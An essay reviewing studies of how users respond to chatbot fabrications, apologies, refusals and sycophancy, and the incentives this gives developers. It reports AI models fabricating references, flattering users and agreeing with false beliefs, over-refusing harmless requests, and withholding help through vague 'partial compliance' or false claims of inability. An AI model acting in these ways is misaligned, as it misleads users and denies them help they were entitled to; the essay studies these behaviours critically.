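Chatbots often apologise when a user points out a mistake. An apology takes the developer almost no effort, so if it restored trust, it would weaken the incentive to prevent the next error. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) tested which apologies people prefer. Their 162 participants read conversations in which a user called Alice caught a chatbot in one of three errors. It invented a research paper on mindfulness, got the time of a reservation wrong, or steered her towards nursing and teaching because she was a woman.

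Participants rated how angry each error would make them and whether they would stop using the chatbot. On a seven-point scale combining the two, the averages were 3.69 for fabrication, 3.43 for the factual error and 3.27 for bias. The differences were not statistically significant (p = .083), so the study gives no firm evidence that people consider fabrication worse than the other errors, but it doesn't show that they consider all three equally bad either.

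On a separate question, however, people were less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the fabrication than after the factual error (p = .0016). They may reasonably have assumed that the wrong time was a one-off mix-up over time zones, but that a chatbot that invented one paper could invent another. The study used only one example of each error, so the result may reflect those particular examples rather than the types of error.

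The participants then compared three kinds of apology, two at a time: a bare "I'm sorry", one that explained the error, and one that expressed sympathy for the trouble it had caused. Overall, they preferred the explanation, but for the fabrication, no preference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Explaining a fabrication may be difficult because an honest explanation also gives users a reason to doubt later answers. In the story, the chatbot admitted that it produced answers from patterns in its training data without checking them, then offered Alice another paper. After that admission, a careful reader would have less reason to trust the second reference. Some participants in the study who rejected explanatory apologies also saw them as excuses or attempts to shift the blame.

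The study by Ashktorab and colleagues shows which apologies people like, but it doesn't show whether apologies reduce the penalty for fabrication. It did not measure whether any apology restored trust, and no group read a version without one. In every version the chatbot corrected its error and Alice left satisfied, and participants were judging her problem rather than their own. An apology can repair trust only after the user has caught the error, as Alice did each time.

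### The fabrications that go unpunished

Users punish fabrications at least mildly, but only when they detect them. The ones they miss are probably better written than the ones they catch. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 58% of the people who had encountered a fabrication said they recognised it by the poor quality of the content, so well-written fabrications would have been less likely to appear in their accounts.

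Even people who are looking for errors can miss well-written ones. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators judged answers from several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks grew denser, they relied more on surface features, and wrong but well-formed answers passed as credible. A user reading quickly to finish a task would probably do no better.

Knowing the subject should help people notice errors, because they can compare the answer with what they already know. In the navigation study that Lee and See cite, errors reduced trust more among drivers who knew the city. Yet Yazan and colleagues found that people who felt more familiar with a topic were *more* likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answer. This complicates the idea that fabrications go unnoticed mainly in unfamiliar subjects, but may not contradict it. Average familiarity was only about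 two on a seven-point scale, so the study mostly compared people who knew nothing with people who knew a little. A little knowledge can make "Asian elephants" sound right without being enough to correct it, while an expert on animal cognition would be better able to catch the mistake.

If the repairs cost the same, this gives developers a much stronger commercial reason to reduce fabrication in subjects their users know well than in subjects they don't. Suppose a chatbot produces 50 fabrications in familiar subjects and 50 in unfamiliar ones, and users catch and complain about 30 of the first group and four of the second. Halving the fabrications in familiar subjects would prevent 15 complaints, while halving those in unfamiliar subjects would prevent two, even though users are acting on far more undetected errors in the unfamiliar subjects.

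A developer can also reduce the number of errors users catch without reducing the number its model makes. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people were more likely to reject a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself. If a model contradicted itself less but got just as many facts wrong, it would seem more reliable and users would complain less.

Better models make fewer errors. Yazan and colleagues had planned to take all their questions from a collection that earlier chatbots had answered badly, but newer models got most of them right. The researchers had to write five of the six questions themselves, looking for subjects where sources conflicted or a small detail changed the answer. As obvious mistakes disappear, a larger share of the remaining errors may involve such subjects, where users are poorly placed to catch them.

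## Do users prefer a wrong answer to a refusal?

An honest "I don't know" spares the user a fabrication, but if users rate it poorly, they push developers towards models that guess. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had people rate correct answers, fabrications and refusals in a single session.

### Three kinds of reply, side by side

Each of their 599 American participants saw 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. After each question, a reply that the researchers had prepared appeared as if a chatbot were typing it. One group saw no refusals. Two groups saw refusals to 2 of the 18 questions (11%), and two others saw refusals to 4 (22%). At each of these two rates, one group read only "I'm unable to answer that question" or a near-identical sentence, while the other also read an explanation that the system had found conflicting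 information or too little relevant information.

| Group | Right answers | Fabrications | Refusals | Average satisfaction with refusals (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 9 | 9 | 0 | – |
| Rare, unexplained | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.23 |
| Rare, explained | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.91 |
| Frequent, unexplained | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.24 |
| Frequent, explained | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.41 |

In all four groups that saw refusals, people were most satisfied with right answers, then fabrications, then refusals. Right answers scored about 0.75 points higher than fabrications, which scored about 1.6 points higher than refusals. On these ratings, even a guess that was certain to be wrong would score higher than a refusal.

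Participants had some sense of which answers were false, rating fabrications 0.82 points less accurate than correct answers on a five-point scale. But the average rating for all answers was 3.5, which puts fabrications at about 3.1, just above the midpoint. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer an answer they half believe to no answer, not that they prefer one they know is false. They might have rated a fabrication below a refusal if they had learned the truth, but nobody told them during the session, and many chatbot users never find out either.

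Explaining refusals raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were rare. When refusals were frequent, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant (p = .111). Perhaps people lose patience with a system that keeps failing to answer, even when it explains why. But people in the frequent group also read each of the two stock explanations twice, so the repetition may have annoyed them. Even the rare, explained refusals scored about a point lower than the fabrications.

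### Rating the answers or the system

After the 18 questions, participants rated the system as a whole, including how competent, trustworthy and useful it was and whether they intended to use it in future. These ratings did not differ significantly between the five groups (p = .698). People gave individual refusals close to the lowest possible score, yet they rated a system that refused more than a fifth of their questions about as highly as one that never refused. With about 120 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a fifth of a point, but that would be small compared with how much people disliked the refusals themselves.

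Developers could draw opposite lessons from these users, depending on what they measure. The average rating of individual answers was 3.38 in the group that saw no refusals. Refusals barely changed how people rated the other answers, so replacing four of the 18 answers with unexplained refusals would lower the average to about 2.9. A developer who relied on that average would conclude that refusals were making the product worse and train the model to guess. A developer who asked users what they thought of the product overall would find no damage and leave the refusals alone.

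Ratings of individual answers are more useful for training because they show the developer which reply people liked. Nahar and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850. One reply is "State College", which is false, and the other says the model isn't confident enough to answer. The user may suspect the first reply is wrong and still prefer it because it is concrete. A model trained on many such preferences would learn to guess.

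But the second developer has little incentive to improve the model either. People in the frequent-refusal groups saw seven fabrications instead of nine but did not rate the system any higher. If overall ratings don't rise when a model fabricates less, they give the developer no reason to pay for teaching it when to decline.

Overall ratings were stable except among people with a strong need for definite answers, which psychologists call a need for cognitive closure. These people tend to agree with statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain". Participants one standard deviation above the average on this trait rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that did. They were also worse at telling right answers from fabrications. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for participants one standard deviation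 below the average. The customers most likely to leave a chatbot that sometimes refuses to answer may therefore also be the ones most often misled by a chatbot that guesses.

Participants who saw the AI refuse some questions rated its remaining answers no more accurate, and thought it no more confident in them, than participants who saw no refusals. A developer might have hoped that refusals would increase trust in the remaining answers, since a system that declines some questions presumably has grounds for the answers it does give. Nahar and colleagues conclude that users don't automatically see caution as a sign of good judgement.

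Participants in this experiment were right not to treat a chatbot's refusals as a sign that its other answers were more reliable. The researchers rotated the refusals across questions instead of placing them where a model was unsure, so half of the remaining answers were fabrications in every group. Someone who used a well-calibrated chatbot for months might learn that its answers were more reliable because it sometimes declined, but the experiment couldn't test this because the median session lasted under 17 minutes.

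### "I don't know" and "I won't"

The refusals in that experiment were admissions of ignorance, not policy refusals. *Cannot or Should Not?*, a workshop paper on how models learn to refuse, makes this distinction in its title. An honest "I don't know" protects the user from a false belief, but a policy refusal often protects someone else, such as a person the user wants to harass, so the user has less reason to be grateful for it.

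In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) compared technical and ethical refusals. Technical refusals cited a lack of ability or information, such as having no access to the current price of gold. Ethical refusals cited law, safety or propriety. Pasch used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, read replies from two models and choose the better one or declare a tie. He hand-labelled 3,500 replies, used them to train a program to recognise refusals, and applied it to nearly 50,000 comparisons.

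| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Technical refusals won 13% of the time against a normal answer, while ethical refusals won only 4%. The difference remained after Pasch adjusted for which models were competing and how long their replies were. Replies that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task won 27% of the time against normal answers.

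Pasch suggests that people accept a technical limit as a fact about the machine but take an ethical refusal as a judgement on themselves. Many models word their refusals as judgements. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave 200 harmful requests to 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given: none, inability, the developer's rules, or that the request was wrong. Most of the models mainly said the request was wrong, which puts the blame on the user.

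The votes can't show that moralising causes the extra penalty, because people who receive the two types of refusal have usually asked for different things. Someone who asks for today's gold price may half expect a chatbot not to have it, whereas someone who asks for a rude joke may not see why it should refuse. If the wording is responsible, though, developers have a small incentive to make their models dishonest, because a model would lose fewer votes by claiming to be unable to do something its rules forbid.

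### Better ways to refuse

Some changes to a refusal's wording are harmless. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of denial in two studies, one on technical limits and one on policy. Participants found brief denials without a reason the most frustrating and the least useful and appropriate, and generally liked denials that diverted them to something else. In the Chatbot Arena votes, longer ethical refusals also did better, as did those that engaged with the user's request.

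In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the style of a refusal matters more than the user's reason for asking. The 480 participants played users with either an innocent or a malicious motive. For example, a participant might ask how to recover deleted messages from a phone, either to rescue a relative's family messages or to expose someone else's private conversations. The reply was either a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal, including "partial compliance", a deliberately vague answer with no mention of anything being withheld. Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales.

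| Reply | Satisfaction | Willingness to keep using the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 4.28 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Refusal with an offer of something safer | 2.78 | 3.24 |
| Bare refusal | 2.07 | 2.51 |

Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance because it reduces satisfaction less than half as much as a bare refusal does, while withholding the details a criminal would need. But users may prefer it partly because they don't realise the chatbot has refused them. Someone with an innocent motive who gets a vague answer might conclude that nothing better exists, whereas after an open refusal they would at least know to look elsewhere. A developer that adopted the technique to protect its ratings would be replacing open refusals, which users notice, with failures they might miss.

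Participants also preferred full answers when they were playing someone malicious, but those answers contained only harmless information, such as a list of classic jokes, that their character planned to misuse. Zheng and colleagues had worded the requests neutrally and checked that none of the replies contained anything harmful. The participants were also only acting, and the researchers could not verify that they stayed in character.

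Compared with a full answer, a bare refusal lowered participants' satisfaction by about 3.9 points when their motive was innocent and by about 3.0 when it was malicious. People therefore seem to give a justified refusal some credit, but they still dislike it strongly. These figures come from adding up all the relevant terms in Zheng and colleagues' regression. Zheng and colleagues conclude instead that participants with malicious motives took refusals worse, but they base this on individual terms.

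### Do people leave?

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the logs of 15 models to estimate whether refusals drive users away, which ratings and votes don't show. The method relies on chatbots choosing their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse one user's request and fulfil an identical request from another. In one pair of conversations, two people sent the same request for a gangster's speech that was "a little more violent". The model refused one of them, who stopped there, and wrote the speech for the other, who continued the conversation.

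Kireyev compared many such cases, all involving requests that a moderation program had scored as at least slightly risky, and counted how many users sent another message. Of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, seven showed that a refusal reduced the share of users who continued, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no distinguishable effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and it shrank to 13.4 and then 9.8 points in the next two versions Kireyev examined.

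Simple comparisons can greatly exaggerate how many users leave because of a refusal. Among users of a model called Koala, the share who continued was 21 percentage points lower after a refusal, but only about 3 points lower when Kireyev compared similar requests. People who send risky requests tend to leave early whether or not the model refuses. A developer that relied on the raw figures might loosen its safeguards to keep users who would have left anyway.

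Users who continue a conversation aren't always satisfied, either. After refusals by GPT-3.5, 78% of the follow-up messages that contained any text repeated or escalated the request. Other people may stop because a good answer left them with nothing more to ask. The logs also come from older models on research websites that attracted enthusiasts, and a person who abandons one conversation may return the next day. Kireyev's results show that refusals have a real, though often modest, negative effect on users' behaviour, but they don't show how many customers a developer loses.

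### Are users right to punish refusals?

Over-refusal is a defect, and users who mark it down are giving the developer accurate feedback. Of the ethical refusals in Pasch's data, 70% answered requests that OpenAI's moderation program did not flag as harmful, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Models can also admit ignorance too often. Nahar and colleagues cite a test of factual questions in which a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of fabrication when it answered, but wrongly refused 57% of the questions that had answers. A developer that ignored complaints about such a model would leave people without help they could safely have had.

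Users also mark down justified refusals. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals of unflagged requests won 7% of their contests and lost 55%. Refusals of flagged requests did a little better, winning 11% and losing 43%. About a quarter of the contests that ethical refusals lost involved flagged requests. The moderation program makes mistakes, so some flagged requests were probably harmless and some unflagged ones harmful. Even so, a developer that trained its model only to win back lost votes would weaken warranted refusals along with needless ones.

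Low ratings for "I don't know" have the same problem, because they don't show whether the model could have answered correctly or would have made something up. The user usually can't tell either, since they asked because they didn't know the answer.

Developers can separate warranted refusals from unwarranted ones if they sort the requests first. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a training method that does this for policy refusals. On requests known to be harmless, one program scores how helpful the reply is, another checks whether it is a refusal, and the model learns from the average of the two scores. This penalizes the model for refusing harmless requests without teaching it to comply with dangerous ones. For admissions of ignorance, the equivalent would be a set of questions whose answers the developer knows. In both cases, someone other than the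 user has to decide when a refusal is warranted, and the developer has to pay for that work.

A developer also has to consider what its rivals will answer. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) models how people pick between chatbots, using choices made on the same voting website, by then called LMArena. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which allowed weaker open-source models to compete for risky requests. Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that requiring every developer to follow the same refusal policy could remove this advantage and concentrate the market further in favour of the proprietary models. Without such a rule, a developer that refuses a dangerous request may lose the user to a less cautious rival that fulfils it.

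## Does sycophancy cost trust or earn it?

A correct refusal can annoy people, while sycophancy can please them and leave them worse off, so they may reward the developer for sycophancy. But people tend to distrust someone who flatters them too much, and they might distrust a chatbot that does the same. Experiments have found both reactions.

### Taking the user's side

Cheng and colleagues published their experiments on sycophancy in *Science* in March 2026, with a third experiment that brought the total to 2,405 participants. In the most realistic of the three, 800 people each had an eight-turn conversation with a chatbot about a real conflict from their own lives. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to endorse what the person had done and another to disapprove of it.

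People trusted the endorsing chatbot more, rated its replies 9% higher for quality, and rated their likelihood of returning to it with similar questions 13% higher. But they were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects on judgement were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones.

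Many participants don't seem to have recognised the endorsement as flattery, since they often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it was an AI's trusted the reply less, but its advice swayed them just as much.

Commercial chatbots often take the user's side without being told to. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases.

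However, these experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and did not include a neutral chatbot. Their results may therefore reflect people's dislike of criticism as much as their liking for flattery. A developer might earn the same ratings with a chatbot that avoided criticizing users without flattering them.

### A choice of three chatbots

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added the missing neutral option. Each of 500 people described a personal situation on which they wanted advice, then talked briefly to three chatbots, which had no descriptive labels and appeared in random order. One agreed with and supported the user's views, one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned the user's reasoning.

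When asked which chatbot they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

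So the people who chose the flattering chatbot weren't mistaking it for the best adviser. They may have wanted company or comfort more than advice. Nearly half chose another chatbot, so a developer could still attract users with a less agreeable one. However, each conversation lasted only three turns, and nobody had to pay for the chatbot they chose.

Three turns may also be too few for flattery to start to annoy people. In a separate experiment with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues had most participants hold 12 conversations over three weeks with one of the same three kinds of chatbot, while the rest used none. The suggested topics involved questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, where agreement could do harm.

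Users of the sycophantic chatbot consistently found it more helpful, felt better after talking to it, and were more inclined to act on what it told them than users of the other two chatbots. They increasingly felt that it understood them, although it kept no memory between conversations. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than users of the neutral chatbot were (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

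The neutral chatbot may have been unusually dry, because Ibrahim and colleagues ran its replies through a second step that removed validating language. The experiment therefore can't show how a sycophantic chatbot would fare against one that was kind but candid.

### The gap between accuracy and approval

People say they want the truth from AI. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which truthfulness was the value people mentioned most often. The paper then examines whether people approve of a chatbot that sticks to the truth when its user disagrees.

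They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas. Three of these came from written instructions:

- The objective persona was to judge claims on their merits, disagree where appropriate, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. Its instructions also told it to remain respectful.
- The soft-sycophantic persona was to look for reasons why the user might be right and express any disagreement very gently.
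- The hard-sycophantic persona was to put agreement ahead of accuracy and move towards the user's view whenever the user pushed back.

The fourth, the baseline, had no such instructions and behaved as the model normally does.

Naveed and Fain first tested the personas without human participants. In one test, each persona answered questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions, while a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. In another, each persona judged the same conflict twice, once from each side's point of view. A persona that told both sides they weren't at fault was being sycophantic.

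Then 200 people each talked with one of the personas about three policy questions: whether social media companies should moderate content more strictly, whether a four-day week should become standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. They rated the chatbot on five-point scales. The last two columns of the table show how much higher each persona scored than the objective one, after statistical adjustment.

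| Persona | Final accuracy under pressure | Told both sides they weren't at fault | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 24.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The objective persona was the most accurate under pressure but received the worst ratings. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the baseline, and its average trust rating was 3.73, compared with 4.26. The four personas differed in how readily they gave in, but all scored between 53% and 55% on general-knowledge questions that nobody disputed.

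But adding sycophancy to the baseline didn't raise its ratings further. On these figures, a developer that trained for approval would make an objective model more agreeable until it resembled the baseline, then neither gain nor lose approval by going further. The hard-sycophantic persona's accuracy under pressure was 51 percentage points lower than the baseline's, with no detectable difference in respect, satisfaction or trust. With only about 50 people per persona, the experiment could have missed modest differences, though probably not a drop in ratings proportional to the drop in accuracy.

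Naveed and Fain acknowledge an important limit to this gap. They measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in policy discussions, which had no agreed right answer, so no participant watched the hard-sycophantic persona abandon a fact and then gave it a good rating. The experiment also didn't separate agreement from tone, so people may have disliked how the objective persona disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

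The objective persona may also have unsettled people. Participants became less confident in their opinion after 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% with the baseline. Losing some confidence is good for people who hold a view too firmly, but it probably doesn't feel like a benefit to them.

In a second study, 198 other people wrote two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about a noisy neighbour, and revised them with feedback from one of the personas. People who had the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those who had the soft-sycophantic one. An AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. Candid feedback therefore led people to write more without measurably improving their emails, at least on a task that many may have found easy. Customers who chose the more agreeable assistant for such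 a task would have lost little.

### When flattery backfires

Yu and Rau (2026) found that, past a certain point, more agreement lowered trust (*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*). About 1,000 people read descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life, each followed by an AI reply at one of five levels of agreement. A critical reply challenged the user's view, a neutral one took no side, and an affirmative one gave limited, polite support. A sycophantic reply took the user's side and praised them, and a hyper-sycophantic one glorified them.

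Trust was higher for neutral or affirmative replies than for critical ones, then fell at the two sycophantic levels. Ratings of the AI's competence followed the same pattern. This pattern could also explain part of Cheng and colleagues' result. They compared disapproval with endorsement, which roughly correspond to the two ends of the range from critical to sycophantic, and either end could score higher depending on how harsh the criticism was and how excessive the flattery was.

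The decline was especially clear in conflicts at work and milder in some personal ones. In conflicts over personal relationships, people found the most extreme flattery warmer than the level below it.

Yu and Rau's method probably made flattery easier to spot than it would be in ordinary use. Participants saw a series of replies, so they could compare an effusive one with a restrained one. The questionnaire also included a question about whether the AI was "just telling me what I wanted to hear", which invites suspicion. And the conflicts weren't the participants' own, which made the praise easier to see through.

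Sycophancy also reduced trust in an earlier experiment. In *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), participants used a language model and then chose whether to keep using it. Those given a sycophantic version reported less trust in it and relied on it less than those given the standard version. They could check whether its answers were accurate, which people seeking advice about a quarrel can't do.

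Some users run such checks themselves. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users, all from the second half of 2025. Users detected sycophancy by putting the same request to a rival chatbot, asking a question with the opposite slant, or praising an idea they knew to be bad. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up proposed deliberately weak business plans, and it supported them all. That person also reported switching to Grok, a rival chatbot.

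Many people who noticed the flattery kept using ChatGPT, although a developer would fear losing them. Some skipped over the compliments, and others wrote standing instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 8% of the discussions concerned such instructions, while only 1.3% concerned a loss of trust.

Users disagreed about sycophancy. About 9.5% of the discussions expressed negative feelings about it or related behaviour, and about 10% expressed positive ones. Some of the users who defended it were lonely or in distress and valued a chatbot that didn't judge them. These percentages are rough because Noshin and colleagues got them by counting words from prepared lists. They also found the posts by searching for terms related to flattery, so the percentages don't show what share of all ChatGPT users care about sycophancy.

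### Does it depend on whether people notice?

Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may stop preferring sycophancy once they recognise it, which could explain most of these results. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for this.

In one experiment, 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that opened with a balanced view. One version then moved to the user's side, while the other kept giving both sides. Each version was either full of compliments or neutral in tone. Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale.

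| | Moved to the user's side | Stayed balanced |
|---|---|---|
| With compliments | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Switching to the user's side made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic but the neutral one more authentic. Several people who used the complimentary version that switched complained that it was a "yes man". One man whose chatbot had agreed with him in a neutral tone credited the agreement to his own arguments, writing, "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars".

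In an interview for the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun said that people can often recognise excessive flattery, but that subtle changes of opinion in a neutral tone are much harder to detect. If so, users' reactions would push developers to remove the compliments but keep the agreement. This would make the problem worse, because the compliments alert people to it. OpenAI withdrew a conspicuously flattering update to GPT-4o, which is consistent with companies acting on obvious sycophancy.

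The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. Participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary versions 4.97 for how complimentary they were and the neutral ones 4.81. Sun and Wang estimated the effect on trust indirectly, from the link between authenticity and trust, but they also found that compliments raised trust by making the chatbot seem more sociable, and that agreement raised it by irritating people less. Obvious flattery may therefore reduce trust less overall than the fall in authenticity alone would.

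Detectability also helps explain why Naveed and Fain's participants didn't punish the hard-sycophantic persona. In tests on requests for advice and similar messages, the soft and hard versions validated users equally often, in 94.3% of replies. The main difference was that the hard version accepted the user's assumptions without question more often, in 71.6% of replies compared with 58.8% for the soft one. Unlike a compliment, a missing objection is hard to notice unless the user already knows what it should have been.

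The choice experiment fits the explanation less well. Its participants talked to a neutral chatbot, a challenging one and a sycophantic one within minutes of each other, which should have made the sycophantic one's agreement easy to notice. Most of those who chose the sycophantic chatbot had therefore seen the alternatives and still preferred it.

A better test is to tell people outright that the chatbot may be sycophantic. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first said only that the chatbot was an AI, the second added that it might agree with them "even when you are wrong", and the third also warned that this could harm their relationships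 and well-being.

The label that said only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. The warning about agreement slightly lowered trust and people's intention to return, the latter by 0.15 standard deviations. This means that a random person who saw the warning would be less inclined to return than one who saw no label about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. If a permanent warning on the screen does so little, a developer has little reason to worry about users who merely know that chatbots flatter.

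The warnings also didn't significantly reduce people's conviction that they were right or make them more willing to repair the relationship. The researchers conclude that labels change how people see a chatbot without changing its influence over them, but the two results are closer than that suggests. The warning about agreement lowered trust in the chatbot's competence by 0.11 standard deviations and people's conviction of being right by 0.08. Only the first reduction was statistically significant, but the second could be as large as 0.19 within the margin of error.

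A general warning also does little to help people detect flattery in their own conversations. They can accept that a chatbot flatters people and still believe that it agrees with *them* because they are right. Ibrahim and colleagues mention this possibility and cite research on human flattery in which praise still influenced people who had recognised it as insincere.

Detection therefore explains only part of the difference, and what people want from the conversation seems to matter too. A start-up founder loses money if nobody points out the flaw in a plan, and so has a reason to punish a chatbot that hides it. Someone who has just quarrelled with a sister may want sympathy, and may not mind if the chatbot giving it is sycophantic. This explanation fits the sharper fall in trust that Yu and Rau observed in conflicts at work, and the reasons people gave for choosing the sycophantic chatbot.

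Yu and Rau also gave ten current models 20 real conflicts and had AI graders score the replies. The models were more sycophantic about personal conflicts, where people seem to punish sycophancy less, than about conflicts at work. Users' reactions may have caused this difference, but the models may simply respond to personal stories with more sympathy.

### Friendlier models make more mistakes

In their *Nature* paper *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether a developer can please users with a warmer tone without changing the substance of the answers. They retrained five models to sound warmer, using a process similar to the one many companies use, and compared each with its original. Bengio and colleagues cite this study for the figure of 10 to 30 percentage points more errors.

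The warm models were also about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief. They lost the most accuracy when the user expressed sadness or other emotion, which is when a person may be least inclined to check the answer. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives the example of a user who asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model replied that Hitler had killed himself in Berlin. The warm model called the escape an "intriguing piece of history" and wrote that declassified American documents supported the idea.

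Any retraining can damage a model, so the researchers also trained versions to sound colder. These were as accurate as the originals, which suggests that training for warmth caused the drop in accuracy. The models may have learned from examples of friendly writing that friendly people avoid contradicting others.

A developer that trains for warmth may therefore get more sycophancy without intending to. If users then rate the friendlier model higher, the developer could credit its tone when users were partly rewarding its agreement. One of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which varied tone and agreement separately, gives some reason to suspect this. Agreement raised people's ratings of quality and their intention to return, while a warm, humanlike style made no significant difference to either.

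A chatbot can be both warm and candid, however. In Sun and Wang's experiment, the chatbot that paid compliments but stayed balanced seemed about as authentic as the neutral one that changed sides (4.03 and 4.09). They used written instructions to combine compliments with balance, on a subject with no single right answer. A developer would have to achieve this across millions of conversations, including ones with people who are upset and wrong, and check for the errors that can come with warmth.

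### After the bad advice

Most of these experiments measured approval within minutes of the conversation. The baker would give the chatbot a good rating on the evening it praised her plan for a second shop. She would find out whether the plan deserved that praise a year later, when the loan repayments came due. If she then stopped trusting the chatbot, its flattery would eventually hurt the developer. The three-week study shows that approval can last through repeated use, but no experiment has yet shown whether it lasts after a bad outcome.

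*Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from user ratings of real conversations. It examines conversations in which Claude might undermine people's own judgement, for instance by shaping their beliefs or decisions too heavily. This category overlaps with sycophancy but is broader. Among rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often to those with a moderate or severe potential for such harm than to conversations in general.

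The pattern changed when people appeared to have acted on what Claude told them. Anthropic reports that users tended to rate those exchanges poorly, but people who had adopted false beliefs still gave favourable ratings after acting on them. Regret may thus correct users' approval in some cases, but only if they recognise that something went wrong.

The ratings can't show how often that happens. They come only from people who chose to rate a conversation, and researchers could identify an action only if the user mentioned it. Users who quietly regretted following the advice, or never connected the result with the chatbot, would be harder to find than those who came back to complain.

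Personal advice makes that connection especially hard to see. A missed loan repayment is plain evidence against a business plan. But if a chatbot tells a woman she did nothing wrong, she may not apologise to her friend. If the friend then stops calling, she may take this as proof that the friend was unreasonable and the chatbot was right. To find out how common such cases are, researchers would have to follow people for months after they acted on sycophantic advice, record how things turned out, and see who kept using or paying for the chatbot.

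## How users react to long answers and to forgetting

Rambling, like flattery, is a fault that can win approval. People complain about it, but a long answer can also make them more confident that it is right and more likely to vote for it. Forgetting doesn't win approval in this way, because users who have to repeat themselves know at once that something has gone wrong.

### Longer explanations raise confidence

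*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how the length of an explanation affects people's belief in an answer. In one experiment, 179 Americans each saw 40 exam or trivia questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Most knew little about the exam subjects, so they had to judge largely by the explanation. Some explanations were long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some were short (24 to 34 words), and others were only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

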